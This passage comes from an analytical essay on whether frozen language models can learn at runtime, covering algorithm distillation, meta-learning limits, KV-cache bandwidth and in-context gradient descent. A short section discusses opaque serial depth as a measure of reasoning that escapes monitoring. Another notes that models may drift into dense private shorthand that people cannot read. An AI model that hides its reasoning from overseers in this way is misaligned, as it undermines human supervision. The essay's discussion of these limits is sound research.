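These guarantees assume that the test problems come from the same source as the training problems and have chains of the same length, so they don't contradict the result on longer problems. They suggest that the length of a learning process doesn't prevent a model from copying it from demonstrations, as long as somebody has written down every step.

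### From the machine to the program

When engineers train a neural network in a data centre, the chips' circuits stay the same and everything the network learns is stored in memory. A frozen transformer with room to write is similar, with its weights as the circuits and its text as the memory, so fixed weights can't by themselves rule out learning. But a chip that can run any learning program still can't learn until someone installs one.

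Given universality, whether a frozen model is general in Chollet's sense depends on its program, which is the procedure it follows in its text. The model is general if that procedure can learn an unfamiliar subject and build on it with a practical amount of computation, even though none of the model's weights change. The ability to simulate any number of machine steps doesn't make the model general if the procedure learns poorly.

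This weakens the simplest form of the ceiling argument. The deep Q-network's update rule never changes, yet the network learns strategies that nobody programmed. A frozen model may well be limited to the procedures that training installed, but if one of them is a good way of learning, the ceiling could be very high. The argument holds only if training can't install such a procedure, or if text is too poor a memory for the procedure to work with.

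The program also has to run reliably. A model that makes an average of one random mistake per million tokens has a 37% chance of writing a million tokens without an error, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing ten million without one. A simulated Turing machine may never recover from one wrong symbol. A learning procedure can tolerate mistakes better, since later evidence may expose them.

A good learning program could come from text. Books explain how to run experiments and how to study, and public code includes complete learning algorithms. A user can also supply a procedure in the prompt, as in Qiu and colleagues' theorem. But a book on how to study mathematics leaves out most of what a good student does, such as sensing which of two ideas is more promising. The theory of learning from chains suggests why this matters, since most human writing gives conclusions without the steps that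 led to them. A commenter under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* concluded that imitation is unlikely to work when the learner being imitated leaves no written trace of its learning. Byrnes replied that he didn't think such traces would help either.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to write down the steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2023 that it might help models make better use of chain of thought. But a single score at the end of a long chain gives little information about which steps contributed to the result. The tasks must also be ones that a model can't solve with its existing knowledge.

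A model could also search for a procedure while it works, by writing down candidates, trying them on the problem and keeping the ones that succeed. Because it can simulate any program, it could in principle try them all, but there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs that are just 100 bits long. A practical search therefore has to start from good guesses, as GPT-4o's did on the ARC puzzles, and a frozen model's guesses depend on its training. Search can improve on what the model learned from text and reinforcement, but it can't replace that learning.

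### The cost of training a network in writing

The most literal way for a frozen model to learn would be to train a second neural network, writing out each calculation in its chain of thought. A rough estimate for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits shows how much computation this would take.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights in the small network | 25,000 |
| Training images | 60,000, each used five times |
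| Arithmetic operations per weight for each image | 6 (two to compute the output, two to find the correction, two to apply it) |
| Tokens to write out one operation | 10 |
| Writing speed | 100 tokens per second |
| Price | $40 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Fable 5.2 |

The model would also have to make no mistakes and skip no calculations. The total is then

25,000 × 6 × 300,000 × 10 = 450 billion tokens.

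Writing out this training would cost $18 million and take about 143 years. A single image would need 1.5 million tokens, more than the leading models' context windows can hold. A laptop that performs ten billion operations per second would finish the same training in 4.5 seconds, so the written version is a billion times slower. Byrnes had earlier guessed that a network emulating tree search would be a million times slower.

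The result depends heavily on how much the model has to write. Suppose, generously, that it could do all the arithmetic within its forward passes and wrote out only the new weights, at three tokens each, after every 100 images. It would then need 225 million tokens, which would cost $9,000 and take 26 days. A textbook network with only nine weights can learn to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If this takes 1,000 passes through the four possible cases, the model would need about 2.2 million tokens under the original assumptions, which would cost $86 and take six hours.

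So a frozen model can learn by simulating weight changes in text, but only on a toy scale. To learn anything substantial in its context window, it needs a more compact form of learning, in which one written sentence replaces many small weight updates.

### When the model trains a network with code

Most current agents can run programs, so they would not train a network by hand. They can write a short training script, run it on an ordinary computer and have a working digit reader within seconds. Universality also needs no special theorem when the model has a computer, because the computer is already universal and the model only has to supply the program.

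Whether this counts as runtime learning depends on what one counts as part of the system. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the digit reader's weights change while the whole system is in use. If the agent keeps the digit reader and uses it on later tasks, the system has learned at runtime. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes considers a related case in which code gathers data and retrains a language model in a loop. He says the continual learning would then come from the code, not from imitation learning.

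He is right about where the learning happens, but that won't matter to an employer who needs a digit reader. It matters more when the new knowledge has to affect the model's own thinking. Suppose an agent writes a copy of AlphaZero and lets it practise chess until it beats every human player. The agent can get excellent moves from the program, but its own understanding of chess hasn't improved, and it may be unable to explain why a move is good. Another commenter under the essay similarly said that new data affects what a continual learner has already learned, whereas looking something up in a database leaves a language model's existing abilities unchanged.

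An agent could cross that line by training a copy of itself. If it fine-tuned the copy on the day's work and gave it the next task, the system's weights would have changed during use. This would be runtime learning in the full sense, even though the original model was frozen while it wrote the training script. The agent would need access to its own weights and enough computing power, and the companies that sell the leading models don't give customers the weights.

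Running a learning program as code takes much less computation than simulating it, but the agent still needs a good program to run. It can use any published algorithm, but these usually need far more examples than a person does. The digit reader was trained on 60,000 images, while a child can learn the digits from a handful. If Byrnes is right that nobody has yet invented a learning algorithm with the abilities of the human brain, the agent would have to invent one.

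## Whether training can install a procedure for learning

A frozen model's method of learning from context comes from meta-learning during training, and for an ideal network we can derive exactly what this training produces. The result supports the ceiling argument but does not establish how high the ceiling is.

### A network that knows two coins

Suppose a network trains on long sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from one of two coins, picked at random, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. The network isn't told which coin produced the sequence, and it must predict the probability that the next flip is heads. Under the usual training penalty, the best prediction is the frequency of heads among sequences that began the same way. For example, 58% of the sequences that open with three heads and two tails continue with heads, so the best prediction at that point is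 58%.

A network that always gives the best answer is in effect doing Bayesian inference, with the two coins as its hypotheses:

*P*(heads | *x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*k* | *x*) *p*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Here *x* is the flips so far, *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is coin *k*'s chance of landing heads, and *P*(*k* | *x*) is the probability that coin *k* produced those flips. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3.

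Now suppose somebody freezes the network and shows it a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. After nine heads and one tail, the odds in favour of the 70% coin are (7/3)<sup>8</sup>, or about 880 to 1, and the network gives heads a probability of 0.6995. It can never go above 0.7. Compared with someone who knows the coin, it loses

0.95 log<sub>2</sub>(0.95 / 0.7) + 0.05 log<sub>2</sub>(0.05 / 0.3) ≈ 0.29 bits

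per flip, for ever. More flips don't help, because after the first ten the network has already learned nearly everything its two hypotheses allow.

If the training coins instead cover every bias from 0 to 1 equally, the best prediction after *h* heads in *n* flips is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.949 after 950 heads in 1,000. On the 95% coin, a network trained this way loses about 5 bits in total over the first 1,000 flips, while the first network loses about 289. Both networks have fixed weights and differ only in the range of coins they trained on.

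A real network may also depart from the formula where it has no training data. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 95 or more heads in 100 flips less than once in a billion tries, so training almost never corrects what the first network would predict after such a run. The network might still give heads a probability of 0.7, raise it to as much as 0.95 to match the share of heads, or produce nonsense. The proven ceiling applies to the ideal learner, and only experiments can show what trained networks do outside their training range.

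### Training on a record of learning

Byrnes's Breakout example has a real counterpart in algorithm distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022).

Their simplest navigation task, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal in one square. The agent knows its position and gets a point for each step on the goal. After 20 steps, it returns to the centre and starts again, with the goal in the same place. A harder version, Dark Key-to-Door, hides a key and a door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the teacher, on such tasks and saved 2,000 of its learning histories. They then trained a small transformer, the student, to predict the teacher's next action from the preceding few episodes.

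The frozen student improved from one episode to the next on tasks it hadn't seen. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to learn. When the researchers filled the context window with mediocre play, the expert-trained model kept playing at about that level, but the student improved until it was nearly optimal. The student also needed far less experience than its teacher. In one test the researchers kept only every tenth episode of the histories, so each step showed more progress, and the student learned much faster than the teacher had, though its final level was slightly lower.

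Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what an ideal student would do. If *x* is the history so far, *a* the next action and *M* the task, its policy is

π(*a* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*M*</sub> *P*(*M* | *x*) *P*(*a* | *x*, *M*).

The student works out which task it probably faces and then does what the teacher would do on that task. This is the coin formula with tasks in place of coins.

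But the teacher doesn't know which task it faces either. Its next action depends only on its history, so if the student can see all of that history, the last factor is the same for every task and the formula reduces to the teacher's learning rule. The student has to guess the task only when part of the history is missing, and in practice most of it is. In the every-tenth-episode test, the teacher's histories were 2,000 episodes long, while Laskin and colleagues found that a context of two to four episodes was enough for near-optimal learning in a dark room. With a context that short, a student can predict the teacher's moves quite well by noticing where the reward was and going back there, without reproducing the way the teacher's weights changed.

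### How much variety a general rule needs

The usual reply to the coin example is that varied training produces a general rule instead of a list of known tasks. A network can easily store two coins, but storing thousands of separate tasks takes much more capacity, and at some point a single rule that covers them all becomes easier to learn. Laskin and colleagues tested this by training students on different numbers of Dark Key-to-Door tasks and evaluating them all on the same new tasks.

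| Training tasks | Share of all 6,561 tasks | Learning on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | Under 0.3% | None |
| 37, 75 or 151 | 0.6% to 2.3% | Some, but with poor results |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | 18% or 37% | The best results |

A student that had seen 18% of the tasks could handle the others, so it was not just working through a list of the ones it had seen. But every task took place in a room of the same size with one key and one door, so the general rule it learned may have been little more than "search, remember and return".

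A test with slot machines seems to go further. The teacher used the same bandit strategy that a recurrent network copied in the example from one of Byrnes's readers. The better payouts were on the odd-numbered machines in 95% of the training tasks and on the even-numbered ones in 95% of the test tasks, yet the student did nearly as well as the teacher. This change is milder than it looks because one training task in 20 had favoured the even machines, whereas the 95% coin never appeared in training. An ideal Bayesian learner would start with odds of 19 to 1 against the even machines being better, which a few informative pulls could overturn.

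OmniRL, a more recent system, trains on a huge variety of randomly generated decision problems. A reader who recommended it to Byrnes reported that it adapts to standard benchmark tasks very different from its training problems, and that its scores rise with experience as a learning algorithm's would. The reader also noted that it doesn't beat a decent conventional algorithm and works only when observations and actions come from a fixed list. Its adaptation to the benchmarks is better evidence for a general rule than the dark rooms provide, because the benchmark tasks weren't built from the same template as the training problems.

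Variety helps only in the respects in which the training tasks vary. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) recorded teachers in some rooms with ordinary controls and in others with altered ones, such as reversed directions. They then put the trained students into a room with ordinary controls in one half and altered controls in the other, and performance dropped in both halves. The students had seen both kinds of control but never a switch between them, so a Bayesian learner with their experience would try to infer which kind of room it was in, without considering that one room could have both. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that records of learning on unchanging tasks may not teach a model to notice change.

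Even with suitable data, a network may not keep its ability to learn in context. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that this ability is unstable and can fade as training continues and the network comes to rely on what its weights have stored. Collecting the data can also require training thousands of teachers.

### Learning the game or learning to learn

Byrnes considers this whole line of research misleading. He argues that the researchers don't distinguish between what a student might learn of its teacher's discoveries about the tasks, which he calls boring, and what it might learn of the teacher's way of making discoveries, which he calls exciting. He says no one has shown a frozen student working out complicated new strategies for itself, as real reinforcement learning algorithms do.

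One reader tried to change his mind by citing 2023 work by Louis Kirsch and colleagues, who trained a student on records of a teacher learning a single task. They disguised the task in many ways by scrambling what the student saw and shuffling the meaning of its actions. The reader pointed to a graph in which the student did far better than its teacher, which used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Over the 31 episodes shown, the teacher hardly did better than random play.

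Byrnes replied that the result couldn't be what it seemed, because nobody can learn to improve by imitating a teacher that isn't improving. He guessed that the teacher had kept training long after the graph ended, and that the student had seen those later episodes too. The reader had assumed the same. One student had trained on a record with gaps of eight episodes, so its teacher must have run about eight times as long. The reader conceded that the graph didn't show a student exceeding the best play in its data.

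Byrnes compared the student to someone who watches a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat a video game boss, and who then beats it in two. That person has learned how to beat the boss, but not how to learn. The comparison also fits the speed of the students in the dark rooms, which Laskin and colleagues presented as more efficient learning, because a student that has already learned what kind of thing to look for needs less time to find it.

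The reader still defended another graph, in which Kirsch's students faced tasks very different from the one they had trained on. Byrnes found that graph hard to interpret because it didn't show how a random player would score, and the PPO learner used as a baseline did so badly that he suspected poor settings. If the transfer is real, Byrnes's comparison with the friend doesn't cover it, because the friend never played those games.

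Another reader suspected that the transformer's design was to blame and cited *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025), which replaced the transformer with a recurrent design called Mamba. Beaussant and Mounsif tested it on four simulated robots, which had to find out by trial and error where to reach, where to push an object, how fast to run, or which direction to run. Mamba beat a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, but it came close to its teacher's final level only on reaching, the simplest. On the running-speed task, it learned properly only when its context held a thinned-out version of the teacher's whole history. Byrnes remarked that Mamba did not outperform its teacher on any of the four tasks, and that the researchers would surely have mentioned a clever new strategy in the title if they had seen one.

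Ma and colleagues also found that students were limited by their teachers. Their system compresses old episodes into a small memory to retain what it learned before a long interruption. After training on bandit tasks with 50 meaningless steps in the middle, it still matched its teacher when the interruption lasted 200 steps, while an ordinary transformer with a long context got much worse. In Dark Key-to-Door, two other methods scored higher, which the researchers attribute partly to the poor quality of the teacher their system had copied. But those methods needed information that is seldom available, such as the best action in each situation.

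### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes proposes a test in which the record is cut off well before the teacher reaches its best, and the student trains on what is left and then continues in the same environment. A student that has learned how the teacher learns should keep improving past the cutoff, as the teacher did, while one that has only picked up what the teacher knew should level off near that point. He found it suspicious that Kirsch and colleagues reported no such test.

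Nobody seems to have published exactly this test, but Tarasov and colleagues came close in a study of how data quality affects training. They divided learning histories into thirds and trained some students only on the first third. In a typical set of Dark Room histories, the teacher reached the goal in 27% of episodes in the first third, 74% in the second and 98% in the last. Students trained by imitation on first thirds scored no higher than about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is expert performance.

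That looks like a student stuck near the cut, but the scoring makes it hard to tell. Each score is an average over 100 episodes, and the teacher took 200 to learn the task. The teacher can't have succeeded in more than about 43% of its first 100 episodes, so a perfect copy of it would also have scored around 0.4. The students' results were stable over the 100 episodes, whereas a faithful copy of the teacher would have improved a great deal. This is better evidence that the student was stuck, but it is an average over all the datasets, including those with complete histories.

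The same researchers ran a second experiment on XLand-MiniGrid, a more varied set of grid puzzles, again keeping only the first third of each history. After 150 episodes on new puzzles, the student trained by imitation averaged 0.21, less than half the 0.48 average of the shortened histories themselves. It may have had too little data, since the researchers used only 1% of the available records to keep the experiment manageable. An earlier student with 100 times as much data and more episodes to practise in had reached about 0.4.

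Neither experiment shows a student improving beyond the level its teacher had reached by the end of the training data. A fair test would give the student plenty of data and a context long enough to show the teacher's progress, then compare the student's performance in its final episodes with that level. Byrnes is right that this test should be easy to run in an environment as small as Dark Room, where a teacher needs only 200 episodes.

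### Students that beat their teachers

Imitators can outperform the people or programs they learn from, for reasons that have little to do with learning how to learn. This is clearest when the teacher knows what to do but does it unreliably. Suppose that one of five actions is right, and that the teacher chooses it half of the time and picks at random among all five the other half. The teacher takes the right action 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A student that samples its actions in the same proportions makes mistakes as often as the teacher, but a student that always takes the teacher's most common action makes none.

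Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, used noise of this kind to avoid needing real learning histories. They took a program that knew where the goal was, made it act at random at first, and gradually reduced the randomness, so the record looked like a learner's progress. In one set of experiments they never removed the noise completely. The best play in the data earned 6.36 points per episode in Dark Room, and the student earned 14.08. The student also outscored its data in Key-to-Door, with 1.74 against 1.0 out of a possible 2, and in a three-dimensional maze, with 0.92 against 0.52.

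The students played better than anything they had seen, so the ceiling argument is wrong if it means that an imitator can't exceed the best performance in its data. But in Dark Room the demonstrator already knew the way to the goal, and the student mostly had to ignore the noise. The student's advantage shrank as the demonstrator got worse. When the demonstrator averaged only 0.3 points in Key-to-Door, the student learned to collect the key but not to find the door, probably because it had seen too few examples of reaching the door. It presumably couldn't have learned to find the door from a demonstrator that never did.

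A student can also combine what several teachers know. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, imitators trained on a hundred learning histories scored 6% and 11% above the expert level in two simulated walking tasks. Combining the teachers' knowledge may explain this, although the teachers had trained for only 10,000 steps and may have been easy to beat. A language model trains on the writing of millions of people, so it has far more opportunity to average out careless mistakes and combine knowledge that no single author had. Neither effect would lead it to a strategy like the tunnel in Breakout if that strategy were missing from its training data and couldn't be put together from pieces of that data.

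### Training on results instead of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning removes the teacher and adjusts the network's weights θ to make its expected total reward over a whole series of attempts as large as possible:

max<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*M*∼ρ</sub>[ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*T*</sub> ].

Here ρ is the mix of training tasks, and *T* is the number of steps the network gets on each. Exploring early can improve results later in the same series, so this training can reward good ways of learning.

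The training tasks still limit what the network can learn. If it were rewarded for predicting the 30% and 70% coins, it would still fail on the 95% coin. Laskin and colleagues compared their student with RL², an older method that trains a network with memory in this way. After a billion steps of practice, RL² did no better than the student in the dark rooms and only slightly better in a three-dimensional maze. On the slot machines, RL² learned well when the odd-numbered ones paid best, as they usually had in training, but not when the even-numbered ones did. The student handled that change better, probably because its teacher was a hand-written strategy that treats all machines alike.

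Training on rewards has a clearer advantage over imitation when the demonstrations are poor. Tarasov and colleagues used the same records to train students by both methods, and those trained to predict rewards did 17% to 29% better on average across the grid rooms, depending on the method. In XLand-MiniGrid they scored about twice as high as the imitators. One such student, trained on the first third of each Key-to-Door history from 1,000 tasks, reached 0.63 of the expert's level, although the teacher had averaged only about 0.32 in those episodes. The teacher was improving quickly by the end of that third, so the student may have done no better than the teacher did at that point. These students also learned from fixed records and could not try new strategies during training.

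What the training rewards can be a habit of learning as well as success at a task. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, wanted a network that could learn to classify new kinds of images without forgetting the old ones. In their network, a weight matrix *W* rewrites itself after each example:

*W*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + η<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*<sub>*t*</sub> − *v̄*<sub>*t*</sub>) ⊗ *k*<sub>*t*</sub>.

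The matrix itself produces the key *k*, the new value *v* to store under that key, and the learning rate η. The value previously stored under the key is *v̄*. Ordinary training sets only the starting matrix, which therefore contains the whole learning procedure. In training, the researchers showed it one task and tested it on that task, then showed it a second task and tested it on both.

Without the repeated test on the first task, the networks forgot that task when they learned the second. With the test, they learned a procedure that beat hand-designed ones on a standard sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, without storing old examples. On harder sets of images, a comparison with methods built on pretrained models showed that the approach would need to be scaled up. As in Titans, part of the network changes during use, so it isn't strictly frozen. But the results show that training can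 install a way of learning that people have found hard to design, provided that the training tests for it.

The same condition applies to language models. Developers can make ρ very broad by including tasks from programming, mathematics, games and office work. The broader it is, the less a model gains from procedures that suit only one kind of task. Language models also train on far more varied tasks than a set of dark rooms, so the small experiments can't show the limits of this training. But reward within a series of *T* steps only favours habits that help within those steps. A model trained on day-long tasks gets no direct reward for building concepts that become useful after a year, unless the same habits also help within the day.

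How far a procedure keeps working beyond its training length therefore matters, and the known cases reach only twice that length. Ma and colleagues' system trained on sequences of 150 steps and still matched its teacher on sequences of 300. The bandit learner that one of Byrnes's readers built also kept working at twice its training length. In the Breakout example, Byrnes asks for a system to keep improving for ten million more moves after a record of one million.

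## Whether written reasoning can replace changes to the weights

Whatever learning procedure a model acquires in training, once its weights are frozen it has to keep what it learns in its context window, as text and as the cached results of reading that text. Byrnes thinks new understanding can't develop there. He argued this in most detail in an exchange with a critical reader about a model that has never seen linear algebra.

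### A model without linear algebra

Byrnes imagines training a language model from scratch on data that leaves out linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that grew out of it, then putting a pile of linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. He makes the "strong prediction" that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, or take the ideas further.

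Byrnes's reason is that the subject's concepts depend on one another. A typical textbook sentence explains that a row operation on a matrix *M* gives *M′* = *EM*, where *E* is an elementary matrix. Someone who knows none of these terms would not understand it. A student would study the book for weeks or months, and her brain would change until the sentence described something familiar. The model has one forward pass to understand the books well enough to write its first token. It then has another pass for the second token, but its weights have not changed, so the books are as unintelligible as before. He says the model looks at its context window "with fresh eyes" every time, including whatever it has written there.

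He adds that if the student could send her finished notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks of study to understand them. He expects the model to fail just as badly if its context contained the notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the inventors of the matrix.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote. As indirect evidence, he pointed to the billions of dollars that AI companies spend each year on training data, and to the trouble models have with unusual private codebases. The spending shows that knowledge in the weights is valuable, which nobody disputes. The trouble with codebases is more relevant, though a model can also fail there because it wasn't given the right files.

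### How far a result can travel

The critic, who had likened the KV cache to updated weights, thought a model could work out what a matrix is, write a description of it, and consult the cached results whenever matrices came up again.

The cache is certainly large enough. With a million tokens of text, Llama 3 70B's cache holds more than twice as many numbers as the model has weights. The cache also keeps the results of processing earlier text, so the model does not literally start afresh.

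Results pass only upward through the layers. If layer 60 of Llama's 80 layers computes something about eigenvectors on page 200, layers 1 to 60 can't use it when the model processes a later token. Another reader pointed out that the first layer's cache entries only recode the individual tokens. The early layers of a new pass therefore have access to almost none of what the model has understood so far.

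Chain of thought extends the longest possible series of steps from *D*, the number of layers, to *D* × *T* after *T* written tokens. But each return from the top layer to the bottom passes through one token, and a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log<sub>2</sub>(100,000) ≈ 17 bits.

Llama's internal state at each layer is a list of 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. The model would have to write about 7,900 tokens to return one such list to the bottom layer in full. A 500-token explanation carries at most about a kilobyte, and ordinary prose carries much less because many of its words are predictable.

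Safety researchers study this limit for another reason, which is that people can supervise a model more easily if it has to write down its long reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as chain of thought. An approximate formula for a standard transformer appears in Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a follow-up by an AI safety organisation:

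layers × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *h*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 17).

Here *h* is the length of the internal list, *n* is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each unit of depth is one operation on two numbers. For Llama with 131,072 tokens in its context, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. With eight times as much text, it gives 7,120. A model with a longer context window can therefore read much more text, with hardly any more steps to process it before writing something.

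Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000 on this measure, and depth has grown slowly. Text notes, summaries of old context and written messages between copies of a model don't change the figure. In Byrnes's sealed data centre, every new idea would therefore have to pass through text repeatedly, however many copies worked on it. The measure doesn't show whether text is good enough for this, because the count resets to zero at each written token.

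### Explanations a model writes for itself

The critic thought text could be good enough to replace changes to the weights. A model can work out a new concept over many passes, then state it in words that its early layers can process quickly. The cache entries for the full stop that ends the statement might then hold a usable representation of the concept, even in those early layers.

Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain such statements already, for example that a matrix is a linear transformation. He sees the model's own writing as an extension of the textbook. Some textbooks are better than others, but he claims that no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that has never met linear algebra. The model would first have to understand matrix multiplication, which has its own prerequisites, and understanding each of these uses up layers.

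That claim seems too strong for eigenvectors themselves. Suppose a rule turns a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as large but has the same proportions. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which has different proportions. A pair that keeps its proportions under such a rule is an eigenvector of the rule. This explanation needs only school arithmetic, so a model without linear algebra could probably follow it in one pass.

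But the method soon produces very long explanations. Suppose each new concept rests on two earlier ones, and a writer replaces every term with its definition until only familiar words remain. A concept ten levels up then takes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 familiar words to explain, and a concept 20 levels up takes about a million. Mathematicians avoid this by getting so used to each concept that they no longer need the definition. The disagreement between Byrnes and his critic is about how far a model can do something similar in its context before it runs out of layers.

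In his last reply, the critic argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write for its own early layers, perhaps with analogies that suit it particularly well, and to produce several explanations so that later passes have a choice. It could also teach the model to notice when it has failed to understand a passage and to look for a better one. Byrnes's comparison with a printed textbook leaves this out, because a textbook can't respond to a reader's confusion. The critic admitted that the process might be messy and extremely inefficient, but he said the same of human progress in linear algebra, which he thought came down to a handful of important contributions.

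Training of this kind might also change the language of the notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that rewarding a model for notes its copies can use would make it better at writing and understanding them, with some risk that the notes become very dense and hard for people to read. A private shorthand could carry more information per token than English, up to a limit of 17 bits.

The two didn't reach agreement. The critic accepted that current models would fail the linear algebra test and became slightly less confident about near-future models, though he still thought they could plausibly succeed. Byrnes maintained that no text would be enough. Another participant sided with him, arguing that human learning changes the brain through an enormously long series of steps, and that an algorithm that compressed this into about ten steps of concept formation would probably fail in practice.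 That is a good argument about a single pass, but a model that writes gets many passes, so its success depends on how much of each pass's progress the text preserves.

### Gradient descent inside the network

Byrnes grants that a context can imitate a few weight updates, citing *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). The paper shows how a simplified version of an attention layer, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, can perform one step of gradient descent without changing any weights.

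A small example shows how. The context contains two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the answer to 3. A learner that assumes *y* = *wx* and starts with *w* = 0 would correct *w* by

Δ*w* = (η/*N*) Σ (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *wx*<sub>*i*</sub>) *x*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *N* is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.3, then Δ*w* = 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5, and the learner's answer is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

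The attention layer reaches the same answer without a *w*. It multiplies the 3 by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these numbers to weight the examples' outputs, giving 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scales the sum by 0.15 to get 4.5. It also subtracts its prediction for each example from that example's output, which leaves 0.5 and 1. The next layer repeats the procedure on these remainders and adds the result to 4.5. Two layers give 5.63 and three give 5.91, while the correct answer is 6.

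Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small networks on problems with ten inputs instead of one. A single-layer network learned almost exactly this procedure. Two- and five-layer networks beat the same number of plain gradient steps and matched an improved version that also transforms the inputs. When each example's input and output arrived as separate tokens, as they would in ordinary text, a two-layer network performed only one step because it used its first layer to pair them up. The researchers warned that their findings covered only small transformers and simple regression problems, and that the procedure might be one of several ways models learn from context.

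The number of layers therefore limits the number of steps, as one of Byrnes's critics argued, but some steps can achieve much more than others. In the example, each step removes three quarters of the remaining error, and a standard formula solves the same problem without gradient descent. A frozen model that used a better learning method than its teacher's could learn more in 80 steps.

Writing out intermediate steps can let a network take more gradient steps than it has layers. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a one-layer network that is given examples of a linear rule and has to find the rule's hidden weights. The paper proves that if the network has to answer at once, it can do no better than a single gradient step. With 20 examples and ten hidden weights, the paper's formula for that step implies that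 about 35% of the original squared error remains on average. If the network can produce intermediate answers and read them back, the same layer can take many steps and come very close to the right weights.

Ordinary training produced this solution. The researchers trained the network to predict the next entry in a record of gradient descent, and afterwards it carried out the procedure on new problems. Imitation learning thus gave the network a learning algorithm, though a tiny one. This result weakens Byrnes's view that written traces of a learning process make no difference. But each entry was the complete list of weights, which the network read back as a numerical vector rather than as words. Ten weights would fit easily into text, but writing out millions would run into the practical problems of training a network in writing.

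In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) studied how worked examples in a model's context help it learn a task. They proved that when the examples show the intermediate steps, the whole task is only about as hard to learn as its hardest step. One of their tasks was to work out whether a few particular bits in a string contain an odd number of 1s, without being told which bits matter. Their learner can't learn this from answers alone, however many it sees, but it can with suitable intermediate steps. Existing language models also did better when the examples showed the steps, and on some problems went from nearly random guessing to nearly perfect answers.

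These results support the critic, because they suggest that a subject divided into small enough steps needn't become harder to learn as it gets longer. But the number of layers limits how many steps the network can learn. The network that Yang and colleagues constructed needs *k* × *t* layers to learn a chain of *k* steps if it takes *t* gradient steps on each. With 80 layers and five gradient steps on each, it could learn a chain of 16. Somebody also has to find the right intermediate steps, which is much of the work of developing a new science.

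### Context as a change to the weights

The critic's comparison between cached text and updated weights has an exact mathematical form. In a transformer, each attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it on to a block of ordinary weights. Let *a* be what the attention layer passes on when there is no context, *a* + δ what it passes on when there is, and *W* the first matrix of weights in the block. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use the identity

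*W*(*a* + δ) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*,  where Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*a*‖².

Deleting the context and adding Δ*W* to the weights would produce the same output as keeping the context. The researchers worked out the corresponding changes for every layer of a ten-layer network, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Each change has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update.

This supports the critic's claim that context and weights don't differ in principle. But the identity holds for any network, including an untrained one with random weights, so it can't show that a model understands its context. Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as a kind of gradient descent, but they point out that one can describe any series of additions to the weights this way by choosing a suitable measure of error. Their experiments on linear regression problems are better evidence,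 because the changes implied by the context pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning the network on the same examples.

The implied change also depends on which token the network is processing, because both *a* and δ do. In effect, the network makes a new temporary change for every token it writes, which is close to what Byrnes means by fresh eyes. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace these temporary changes with one fixed change, fitted to up to 100 sample questions about the same context. In a one-layer network doing linear regression, the fixed change came close to matching the full context, even on new questions. It is much harder to say whether a single change could replace a whole textbook in a large model.

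Real training also differs from the implied changes because it sends the output error back through every layer, so even the first layer's weights change in response to that error. The implied change in the first layer depends only on the tokens in the context. A student's early perception of a page improves as her understanding deepens, but a frozen transformer can approximate this only by adding better text to its context.

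### Networks that pass their internal state forward

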